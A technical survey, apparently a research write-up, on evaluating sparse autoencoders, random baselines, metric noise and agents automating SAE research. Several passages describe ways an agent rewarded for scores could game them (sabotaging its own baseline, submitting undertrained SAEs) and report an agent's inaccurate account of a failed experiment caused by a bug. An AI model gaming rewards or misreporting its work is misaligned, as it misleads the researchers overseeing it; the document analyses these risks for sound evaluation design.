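In a single-seed test on 200 latents, the soft-frozen SAE scored about 0.88 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Some latents from the partly random SAEs seemed to represent abstract concepts, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. JumpReLU and TopK gave broadly similar results.

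Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong for reconstruction. On layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen SAE leaves 45 percent more variance unexplained than the fully trained one. In the paper's significance tests, fully trained SAEs had higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, with only three seeds each.

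The summary figures also combine results from different baselines, using the best one for each score. On layer 12, the frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on RAVEL, but neither comes close on both.

The RAVEL scores from the other two layers are not informative. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0 for changing the intended fact and about 1 for preserving the others, which averages to 0.5. All the SAEs on those layers, including the fully trained ones, score between 0.49 and 0.54. Their scores are similar mainly because none of them edits facts much better than doing nothing.

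Each baseline also keeps a trained part. Probing and auto-interpretability depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn, so good scores on these two tests are less surprising. The frozen encoder is the better null baseline for them. On layer 12, its probing accuracy is 0.638, well above the 0.5 of random guessing, because some of 74,000 random latents will correlate with almost any concept. But only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability, so that test did detect most of the damage.

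### How random is a cosine of 0.8?

The soft-frozen decoder has the most striking results, and they depend on whether its directions really count as random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a rotation of about 37 degrees. If $r$ is the starting direction, the final direction can be

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random $r$ is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so $u$ can point almost straight at the feature. The latent's cosine similarity with that feature can then reach about 0.6.

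This is far from what chance would give. Even the closest of 74,000 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 to a given feature. In the absorption example from Gemma, a latent with a similarity of 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction carried enough information to determine the model's answer, so a component of 0.6 is large enough for a latent to have a real effect.

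Korznikov and colleagues defend the limit with a different calculation, showing that a feature in an arbitrary direction has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent. The calculation is correct for exact alignment, and a similarity of 0.6 would also fall below their threshold for recovery. But a latent can partially represent a feature, and their test scores don't require exact alignment.

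They also tried stricter limits on layer 12 of Gemma. The values in the second column below follow from the geometry, and the last row is for the frozen decoder with the same kind of random starting directions.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
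| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Allowing a learned component of 0.31 raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691 and RAVEL from 0.562 to 0.681. The small movements therefore account for much of the soft-frozen SAE's performance on both metrics, so it is better described as a constrained SAE than a random one. Probing scores barely change with the limit, as expected if probing depends mostly on the encoder.

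The soft-frozen results still support the narrower conclusion that auto-interpretability and RAVEL scores can stay high even when no latent's decoder direction is close to a feature. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit partly because an ordinary JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 percent of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still near their starting values. An agent that judges designs from short training runs could therefore be comparing SAEs whose dictionaries have barely changed from their starting values.

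### Scoring the gain over a baseline

For new SAE architectures, Korznikov and colleagues recommend a simple protocol:

1. Train all three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE.
2. Evaluate them on every score that supports the claim of better features.
3. Repeat with several seeds where possible.
4. Examine the gap on each score separately instead of giving one pass or fail.

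An evaluator can turn this into a reward by subtracting the baseline:

$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{candidate}} - S_{\text{null}}$$

In the example below, the first row uses the results for layer 12 of Gemma, and the two submissions are hypothetical. Submission A rescales the activations so that concepts are easier to detect even with random latents. Submission B improves how the encoder learns.

| SAE | Probing | Its frozen-encoder baseline | Gain |
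|---|---|---|---|
| Current BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.638 | 0.083 |
| Submission A | 0.745 | 0.680 | 0.065 |
| Submission B | 0.736 | 0.638 | 0.098 |

A has the highest raw accuracy, but most of its apparent progress would have occurred without learning which inputs each latent should respond to, and B has the largest gain over its baseline. The ranking changes only because each submission has its own baseline. Subtracting one fixed baseline from every score would leave A in first place.

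Separate baselines let an agent cheat by making its own baseline fail, which increases its gain. A baseline can also fail by accident. In one of the Llama experiments, a frozen-decoder JumpReLU SAE collapsed, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.500. The fully trained SAE scored 0.798, so its gain over this baseline was 0.298. When the random directions were chosen another way, the baseline worked and scored 0.685, and the gain was only 0.113. The evaluator should therefore run the baselines, check that they trained properly, and keep a standard one of the same width and L0. The reward can then subtract whichever baseline scores higher.

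A random language model can serve as the baseline for auto-interpretability, but subtracting its average score could reward an agent for abandoning abstract latents. Single-token latents are easy to explain, so a trained model with more abstract latents might score lower than a random one. Comparing latents with similar token entropy would avoid this. Among the example latents from layers 0 to 16 of Pythia-6.9B, three from the trained model and two from the randomized one have an entropy above 0.3. The average AUROC is 0.89 for the trained model's three latents and 0.64 for the randomized model's two. This difference is much clearer than the one between the overall averages, but it comes from very few latents.

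Both models must also be scored with the same pipeline. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) found that pipeline choices strongly affect auto-interpretability scores, so a baseline copied from another paper could be misleading.

Running the baselines adds considerable compute. Each SAE in the Gemma and Llama experiments took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so a submission and three baselines with three seeds each would take about 144 GPU-hours. Subtracting one score from another also combines their noise. In the Gemma example, the standard deviations across seeds are 0.026 and 0.013, so the gain from one pair of runs has a standard deviation of about 0.029, nearly twice the difference between B and the current method. During the search, an evaluator could reward scores that need less compute, then calculate gains only for the finalists.

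Even a precise measurement of the gain over a random baseline would not reveal most of the failures that come from optimizing sparsity and reconstruction, so evaluators still need to test for them directly. An SAE that mixes correlated features has learned those mixtures from real data, so it should easily beat a random dictionary. In the 50-feature experiment from *Sparse but Wrong*, the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 would still score higher than the true dictionary after the same baseline was subtracted from both. A general latent with gaps from absorption can also predict concepts far better than a random latent.

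## What AI agents did when set to improve sparse autoencoders

Most evidence on how an AI agent would respond to a reward for sparsity and reconstruction is indirect, because it comes from experiments on SAEs rather than on agents. In the best-documented agent run, from March 2026, the agent was instead rewarded for making SAEs trained on artificial data recover features the researcher already knew. It succeeded by a wide margin. In follow-up tests, some variants reconstructed their inputs better but matched the true features less closely.

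When SAEBench came out, some researchers expected SAE design to suit automated research because the field had many untried ideas and SAEs cost little to train. By one estimate, a dollar of compute could train six SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on Gemma 2 2B, using 200 million tokens. This excludes evaluation, which costs far more on SAEBench. Artificial data avoids most of the evaluation cost because the correct answer is known.

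### An artificial benchmark with 16,384 features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench in February 2026. It generates activations from 16,384 features and includes several conditions that cause trouble for real SAEs. Each activation takes four steps:

1. Draw which features fire, with some correlation between them. The base firing rates run from 40 percent for the most common feature to 0.05 percent for the rarest.
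2. Draw a strength for each firing feature. The average strength falls from 5.0 for the most common features to 4.0 for the rarest.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A child can fire only if its parent does, siblings never fire together, and a stronger parent makes its child stronger.
4. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength and add the results in a space of 768 dimensions, along with a small constant offset.

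With 21 features for every dimension, the features' directions have to overlap. A feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbor averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They recommend using SAEs with only 4,096 latents so that, as in real SAEs, the dictionary is too narrow to represent every feature.

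Two scores compare an SAE with the known features. For F1, each latent acts as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction. Its F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and the SAE's score is the average over its latents. The second score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), ignores firing and compares directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over them:

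$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, $w_j$ a decoder direction and $d_i$ a feature direction, both of length 1.

A latent can do better on one score than on the other. If it fires exactly when its feature is present, but its decoder direction also contains half of a perpendicular feature, its F1 is 1 and its similarity with the feature is 0.89. A latent with the correct direction that misses half the feature's occurrences, and never fires when the feature is absent, has a similarity of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. F1 also allows several latents to match the same feature, so an agent rewarded only for F1 could match many latents to the features that are easiest to detect. MCC discourages this because it matches each feature to only one latent.

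Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each value. The best architecture, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Logistic regression probes, which learn from the correct labels, averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, as it did for the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope.

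The benchmark is limited because its features are all linear directions and nobody knows how much hierarchy, correlation or overlap a real model has. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat it as a minimum test, because an architecture that fails when the usual assumptions about features are true by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that an architecture will work on one.

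### How Matching Pursuit exploits overlap

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance on SynthSAEBench but poor F1 and MCC. At each step, their encoder selects the decoder direction with the largest projection onto what remains of the activation and subtracts that projection. If $r$ is the remainder and $w$ the chosen direction, with length 1, the squared error after subtraction is

$$\|r_{\text{new}}\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - (w \cdot r)^2$$

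Any overlap between $w$ and the remainder lowers the error, even if the feature $w$ represents is absent. An ordinary encoder computes every latent from the original activation in one step, so it is less able to select a latent just because it fills in what the others missed.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether overlap was responsible by changing the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536, keeping the SAEs at an L0 of 25. Fewer dimensions force the same features to overlap more. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more variance, but its F1 and MCC fell. The other architectures explained less variance, as one would expect from a harder problem.

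A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why crowding helps. If a remainder is unrelated to any latent, the best of 4,096 random decoder directions would still remove some of the squared error by chance: about 0.9 percent in 1,536 dimensions, 1.7 percent in 768, and 5 percent in 256. An SAE with an L0 of 25 can make 25 such selections for each activation, and training can adapt the dictionary to make them more effective.

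Held-out data would not expose this kind of overfitting, because the directions overlap in the same way on new inputs and so the gain in explained variance carries over. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could see the problem only because they knew the true features and could control the overlap. They suggest this overfitting may explain why more flexible encoders have had trouble beating simple ones.

### The overnight run

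In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin describes giving SynthSAEBench to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Chanin prompted Claude to follow a file, TASK.md, that described the goal and listed ideas to try. A script repeated the prompt whenever Claude finished. In each round, Claude came up with an idea, wrote the code, trained SAEs, and wrote a report that it could read in later rounds. Each training run took about 20 minutes on a single GPU. Chanin occasionally edited the list of ideas while the loop was running.

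F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day, about the same as the logistic regression probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Five changes produced the improvement:

| Change | How it works | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Falling $k$ | Training starts with more active latents than the target and reduces the number steadily | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
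| Fewer links between nested dictionaries | The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE learns from its own error and the full SAE's error, but not from the errors of the sizes in between | An option in Chanin's code, which he also mentioned in the task file |
| LISTA encoder | The encoder corrects its first choice of latents once | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| TERM loss | Inputs with a large error count slightly more | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
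| Sorting by frequency | The latents that fire most often move into the smallest nested dictionaries during training | Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented |

The first change fits the earlier finding that L0 should approach its target from above. A commenter noted that the Llama Scope SAEs had already used the same schedule. Sorting by frequency lets a latent keep a common feature it has learned, even if it was in the wrong part of the dictionary. It also moves dead latents to the outermost part, where they can revive without having to represent a common feature.

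TERM, short for tilted empirical risk minimization, replaces the average loss with

$$\frac{1}{t} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\ell}\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one input. Claude used a $t$ of about 0.002, so an input whose loss is 100 higher than another's gets about 22 percent more weight. Chanin calls the benefit very minor, and credits the LISTA encoder with a few percentage points.

Two of the five changes came from Claude's own reading, and the other three depended on Chanin's code or ideas. Chanin doubts that Claude would have thought of many of the ideas he hinted at on its own. Even LISTA was less new than he first thought, since SAE researchers had already experimented with classical sparse-coding algorithms in 2024, as another commenter pointed out. Claude's main contribution was to search a literature that Chanin didn't know well, adapt what it found, and test it quickly.

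### How the LISTA encoder works

In classical sparse coding, the encoder searches a fixed dictionary for the entries that reconstruct the input. An algorithm called ISTA estimates which entries are active, reconstructs the input, and uses the remaining error to correct the estimate, often over many rounds. LISTA, the learned version from 2010, is a network trained to approximate the same answer in a few rounds.

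Claude's version does one round of correction inside a BatchTopK SAE:

1. Compute the usual encoder values, $u = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$, and keep the largest ones.
2. Decode these into a first reconstruction, $\hat{x}$.
3. Pass the error through the same encoder weights and add a fraction of the result to the original values: $u' = u + 0.3\,W_{\text{enc}}(x - \hat{x})$.
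4. Keep the largest values of $u'$ as the final latents.

To illustrate the correction, suppose three latents have the directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0.5, 0.5, 0.71). The encoder uses the same directions, the offsets are zero, and only two latents may fire. The activation contains A at a strength of 1.0 and B at 0.8, but no C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
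| First encoder value | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Encoder reading of the error | −0.45 | +0.35 | −0.50 |
| Corrected value | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.75 |

C overlaps with both A and B, so its first value is higher than B's, and the SAE wrongly selects A and C. The first reconstruction then has too much of A and C and too little of B. Adding 0.3 times the encoder's output on the error puts B's value above C's, and the SAE correctly selects A and B. The squared error falls from 0.73 to 0.03.

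In this example, the correction improves both reconstruction and the choice of latents. Chanin was surprised to see the encoder and dictionary trained together in this way, because the original method assumes that the dictionary is already known. He is also uneasy that gradients now reach latents that the first step selects and the second rejects, since those latents never have to help with the final reconstruction. When he blocked these gradients, results got worse, and he doesn't yet know why.

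### What more correction did

The result most relevant to a frontier reward came from follow-up tests of the LISTA encoder. Using more than three rounds of correction, learning the 0.3 factor, or giving each round its own weights raised explained variance but made the SAEs track the true features less well. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reports the direction of these effects but gives no numbers. Chanin suspects that the extra freedom lets the SAE exploit correlations or superposition noise, as Matching Pursuit does.

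The agent was rewarded for recovering the known features, so these variants counted as failures. An agent rewarded for explained variance at the same L0 would have kept them, and would have had no reason to start from a Matryoshka SAE, whose explained variance on this benchmark is poor. The run shows that an agent can improve SAEs quickly when its reward measures the right thing, in this case feature recovery. It isn't evidence that rewarding explained variance at a fixed L0 would lead to the same designs.

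From the second round on, the post's pseudo-code subtracts each new reconstruction from the previous error, whereas ISTA would subtract it from the original activation. If the first reconstruction was good, the previous error is already small, and subtracting a whole reconstruction from it pushes down latents that were correct. If the experiments used the same rule, the tests with many rounds would provide little evidence about how a properly iterated encoder behaves. They would still show reconstruction improving while feature recovery got worse, because training can adapt the weights to an odd rule. The Matching Pursuit result doesn't depend on this code and supports the same conclusion.

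### How much of the improvement is real

An F1 of 0.97 with an MCC of 0.84 means the latents fired at nearly the right times, but their decoder directions were still noticeably wrong. Much of this error probably comes from feature hedging in a narrow dictionary. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature activations, which is equivalent to giving it a perfect encoder, and its MCC was only about 0.87. The agent had therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the old baseline's MCC and that decoder's. Chanin doubts that an SAE of this width can score higher without a new kind of reconstruction loss.

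A commenter worried that agents often improve scores by picking designs that did well by chance, because they try far more designs than a person would. The commenter cited *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in which researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and build on the best ones. It generated about 2,500 designs, and the researchers believe that a large early gain came from random seeds that happened to suit their metric. Gains on the test data were smaller than those measured during the search. The researchers reduced the problem by training each design with several seeds before scoring it.

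The search still closed about half of the test-error gap between the starting design and the best probe. Choosing the right architecture mattered much more than choosing the best of 100 seeds. Choosing the best seed lowered test loss by 0.008 on average, while the median loss fell from 0.064 with a simple linear probe to 0.025 with the best architecture.

Chanin agrees that some of his agent's gains are probably noise, but seed luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise in F1. On one GPU, 20-minute runs allow at most 72 attempts a day. If 72 designs were equally good, the best score would be about 2.4 standard deviations too high by luck alone. For most SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the standard deviation across seeds is too small to see on a plot that also shows the differences between architectures. The 0.09 increase in F1 is much too large to be luck of this kind, though luck might explain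 the small benefit of the TERM loss.

Overfitting to the benchmark is a more serious possibility. Every experiment used the same 16,384 features with the same overlaps and firing rates, so training with more seeds wouldn't show whether a design works only under those conditions. Chanin suspects overfitting explains part of the success and planned to build a set of artificial models with different properties. A commenter suggested having a second agent search for realistic settings where the new design does worse than the baselines.

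Results on language models were unclear. With the correction factor at 0.3, the LISTA encoder seemed to break. With lower values, some metrics improved while others got worse, and Chanin couldn't distinguish any benefit from the noise in SAEBench. He thinks sorting by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but proving it would require many more training runs. So far, the five changes are known to help only on one artificial benchmark.

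The agent's own reports were not always reliable either. In one round, a bug kept the new code from testing the idea, and Claude concluded that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after Chanin suggested checking whether the code was running. Anyone who uses an agent's list of failed ideas should check that the experiments ran as intended, because people scrutinize a false negative less than a surprising success. Claude also tended to keep building on its first successes and needed prompting to try something different.

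### A second run with a different answer

Another commenter had given Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier and reported an F1 of 0.989. This informal claim rests on a report that Claude wrote, and the commenter hadn't tested the method on SAEBench.

The method, called leave-one-out refinement, removes latents after the encoder has chosen them and requires no retraining. For each active latent, with value $z_i$ and decoder direction $w_i$, it computes

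$$s_i = w_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) + z_i \|w_i\|^2$$

The score measures how much of the latent's direction would be left unexplained if the SAE removed the latent. If the score is below a threshold, the other latents already cover that direction, so the method sets the latent to zero. According to the commenter, the method removed roughly a third of the active latents.

In the three-latent example, the SAE first selects A and C, which have scores of 0.55 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 removes C, the false one. The method can't bring back B, but the squared error still falls from 0.73 to 0.64. Since L0 falls too, the change would also increase a frontier reward in this case. The two rewards could still lead to different thresholds, because removing a latent with a direction of length 1 lowers the error only if its score is less than half its value, and an agent rewarded for F1 might also remove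 latents above that limit.

An F1 of 0.989 would be higher than the 0.974 of the logistic regression probes, which Chanin had treated as a ceiling. This is possible because a probe detects each feature separately, while the refinement takes the other active latents into account. The comparison is inexact because the probes cover the 4,096 most common features, while an SAE's F1 covers whichever features its latents match. A very high F1 is therefore most convincing alongside a high MCC.

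### Agents with the frontier as their objective

*The Agentic Scientist* (October 2026), a paper on using coding agents for research, includes a task whose main objective is a better tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity on held-out language-model activations. Agents must start from SAEBench and train the autoencoders from scratch, but may change almost anything, including the encoder, decoder, loss, sparsity method and training schedule. An improvement must also preserve the language model's behavior, use features beyond a small fixed subset, and hold across two families of language models.

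These conditions would block some known shortcuts. Preserving the model's behavior protects signals that matter to its predictions but contribute little variance. Requiring a broad set of features makes it harder to submit an SAE that relies on a few dense latents or leaves most of its dictionary dead. Testing on a second model family reduces the risk of tuning a design to one network, the main doubt about Chanin's results.

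Other failures could pass all three. Absorption can leave reconstruction unchanged, and mixing correlated features at a low L0 improves it. Both occur in several model families. The held-out data wouldn't reveal an encoder that exploits superposition noise, for the same reason it wouldn't with Matching Pursuit. These are inferences from the agents' instructions, which show what the agents had to optimize but not which designs they chose.

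A direct test would be to run the same agent twice, separately, on SynthSAEBench, rewarding it once for explained variance at a fixed L0 and once for F1 and MCC, and compare the features that the final SAEs recover. Each training run takes 20 minutes, so the test would be practical. It would measure how much the explained-variance reward harms feature recovery in practice, which experiments on individual architectures can't establish.

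### Agents examining a finished SAE

If agents could reliably judge the latents of a finished SAE, they could help catch these failures. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill in ten agent setups. For each task, an agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or weather forecasts, and access to a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The agent wrote test sentences, saw which latents fired, and submitted the latent it judged to best represent the concept. Each setup attempted 20 tasks three times.

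The evaluation compared each chosen latent with a reference latent that experts had selected. It measured how prominently each latent fired on the concept, how well it separated the concept from similar texts, and whether strengthening it steered the model's writing toward the concept.

| | Best agent result | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.82 (Kimi K3) | 85.56 |
| Separating the concept from other texts | 92.91 (Kimi K3) | 98.92 |
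| Steering the model's writing | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) | 57.75 |

Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding latents that fired on the right texts, but much worse at finding ones that affected what the model wrote. An agent that judges SAE latents mainly by what makes them fire could therefore approve latents of little use for steering.

Some of the agents' mistakes came from misreading their own results. In one attempt at the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 sensibly compared a Portuguese passage with its English translation, but then submitted a latent that had fired more strongly on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). In a task on clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 found that its chosen latent fired at 70.25 on a patient history with no symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible. The same kind of test worked well on other tasks. For example, Claude Opus 5 rejected a supposed cat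 latent after finding that it also fired on "copycat" and "catalytic converter".

Tan and colleagues describe these as errors of interpretation and report no attempts to game the score. The agents had little opportunity to game it, because they had no network access and couldn't see the evaluation texts. An agent that designs an SAE and also controls how it is tested would have many more opportunities.

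## Judging a claimed improvement and designing the reward

An evaluator who rewards an agent for improving SAEs can score reconstruction error at a fixed L0, which is precise but measures the wrong thing. The alternatives measure better things with more noise, and they vary so much in quality that a bad choice could be worse than keeping reconstruction error.

### The case for the frontier

An SAE that reconstructs badly leaves much of the model's activity unexplained, even if its latents look tidy. Measuring reconstruction error also requires no judge model, so an agent has none to mislead.

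Reconstruction error's greatest strength as a metric is its precision. In his May 2026 audit, Chanin trained four SAEs that differed in architecture and L0. For each metric, he divided the spread between the SAEs by how much a single SAE's score varied between training checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 1.8 for auto-interpretability and 0.7 for one of the RAVEL scores. When the ratio is near 1, using one checkpoint to pick the best SAE is close to guessing.

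The four close variants mentioned earlier were Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many smaller nested dictionaries each training step used, from one to four. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order for all three seeds. But the four reconstruction metrics that separated the variants are weaker evidence than they seem, because three measure nearly the same thing and the fourth is the share of latents that are alive. Damage to the model's predictions matters more, and it did not separate the variants reliably.

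The same experiment shows why a precise metric can be a problem. Reconstruction was best with one nested dictionary on every seed, but scores on sae-probes, a probing test, were best with two on every seed when the test used five latents. An agent rewarded for reconstruction would cut back the nesting, which protects against absorption. Chanin did not measure absorption in these SAEs, so the effect of that choice on absorption is unknown.

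### Three tests of the SAEBench metrics

Chanin audited six SAEBench evaluations: two kinds of sparse probing, auto-interpretability, RAVEL, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). He left out absorption because it diagnoses one failure and doesn't claim to measure overall quality. He tested the metrics in three ways:

1. Score one SAE five times with different random seeds. Any difference between the scores is noise.
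2. Score SAEs repeatedly during training. A good metric should rise as training proceeds and tell different SAEs apart.
3. Score SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench and compare the rankings with how well each SAE recovered the known features.

The noise test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents:

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation, $s$ | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
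| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Ordinary sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is for comparing two SAEs that an evaluator has scored once each. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ itself comes from only five runs, the threshold for 95 percent confidence is $2.78 \times s\sqrt{2}$, or about $3.93s$. If the evaluator averages $S$ seeds per SAE, it becomes

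$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $t$ is the usual multiplier for small samples. This gives about $2.3s$ for three seeds and $1.5s$ for five. The paper prints $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from its own formula and would accept too many false improvements.

These thresholds cover only the noise from scoring the same SAE again. A claim about a training method also has to hold when the SAE is retrained with different seeds. Among the four Matryoshka variants, the training seed accounted for 71 percent of the variance in ordinary single-latent probing scores, but only 8 percent in scores from the single-latent version of sae-probes.

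### TPP and SCR

SCR tests whether an SAE has isolated an unwanted signal. The evaluator trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier picks up gender as well as profession. The evaluator then sets the $N$ latents most closely tied to gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

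$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

If the biased classifier is 65 percent accurate, an unbiased one is 95 percent accurate, and removing the latents raises the biased one to 77 percent, the score is 12/30, or 0.4.

TPP uses several classes, such as attorney, dentist and architect, with one classifier for each. The evaluator removes the $N$ latents most relevant to one class and measures how much more accuracy that class's classifier loses than the others lose on average. If the attorney classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose an average of 4, TPP is 0.16.

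Both metrics measure something sensible, but training often lowers them. TPP fell during training for all four of the SAEs that differed in architecture and L0 when Chanin removed 50 or more latents, and rose for all four when he removed 10 or fewer. SCR with 10 latents removed, its standard setting, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. At the faster rate, stopping 500 million tokens early would raise SCR by about 0.03, so an agent rewarded for SCR would have a reason to submit undertrained SAEs.

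Karvonen and colleagues had already found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialized Pythia-1B had higher TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. They caution that this comparison is misleading because classifiers on the random model start from lower accuracy. That is a fair defense of using TPP to compare SAEs on one model, but it doesn't explain why the score falls during training.

### Agreement with known features

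For the third test, Chanin scored 35 SAEs from five architectures on artificial versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tasks. These are the rank correlations with MCC, which measures how closely decoder directions match the true features:

| Metric | Fewest latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
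| TPP (10, 100, 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Even at 10 latents, where SCR looks acceptable, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On a version of the artificial data whose features fire more often, SCR's correlation with MCC was −0.10, though that figure comes from only five SAEs. TPP agrees best with MCC at the settings where TPP scores get worse during training. Chanin's advice against TPP therefore applies to SCR too. Without these two metrics, the SAEBench evidence for Matryoshka SAEs consists of the results on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL.

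Probing did best but had two weaknesses. When the target was a single feature, accuracy with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, so it couldn't distinguish good SAEs from better ones. Probing also agreed less well with F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times. A probe can learn its own threshold and ignore weak false firings, so rewarding probing accuracy does little to discourage an L0 that is too high.

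Auto-interpretability and RAVEL need real text and a real model, so this test couldn't include them. Nobody has checked either against known features in this way.

### What sae-probes measures and misses

The most reliable metric in the audit was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. It uses 113 classification datasets instead of five, which averages out the quirks of any one dataset. It also sets each probe's regularization strength by cross-validation. Chanin credits these two choices for its low noise, although he didn't test them separately.

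When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each latent wrote another latent's direction, its sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, because probing doesn't use the decoder. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with a random encoder and matching L0 still scored 0.745 on sae-probes, which someone could mistake for the score of a weak but useful SAE.

Reconstruction error and sae-probes complement each other, because a shuffled decoder would ruin reconstruction. But using both can still miss feature hedging in latents that fire at the right times.

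### Sensitivity and steering

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, propose a score for a failure that auto-interpretability tends to miss, where a latent doesn't activate on texts similar to those that activate it. They show a language model 15 snippets that activate a latent, have it write 10 similar texts, and count how many of those also activate the latent. Human raters judged 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine examples, so the failures are mostly due to the latents rather than the generated texts.

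Among 1,347 latents with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity also fell as width increased in all seven SAEBench architectures, including Matryoshka.

This measure is a promising complement to the absorption test because it needs no labelled concepts. It would make a poor reward on its own, since a latent that fires on everything has perfect sensitivity. It also leaves out rare latents and those that depend on long contexts, which together made up 79 percent of latents in the widest SAEs. An agent could therefore raise the average by making an SAE's worst latents too rare to be counted.

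Steering tests whether strengthening a latent changes what the model writes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared their auto-interpretability and steering scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65 percent of the time.

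Steering scores depended heavily on which latents were used. On Gemma 2 2B, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, on a scale from 0 to 2, when Wang and colleagues used only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Interpretability had almost no correlation (−0.069) with the percentage gained from this selection, though it could still be related to how well the selected latents steer. An agent rewarded for steering could concentrate on a few strong latents and neglect the rest, so steering is better as a final check for people who plan to steer with the SAE.

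### The best of 100 useless variants

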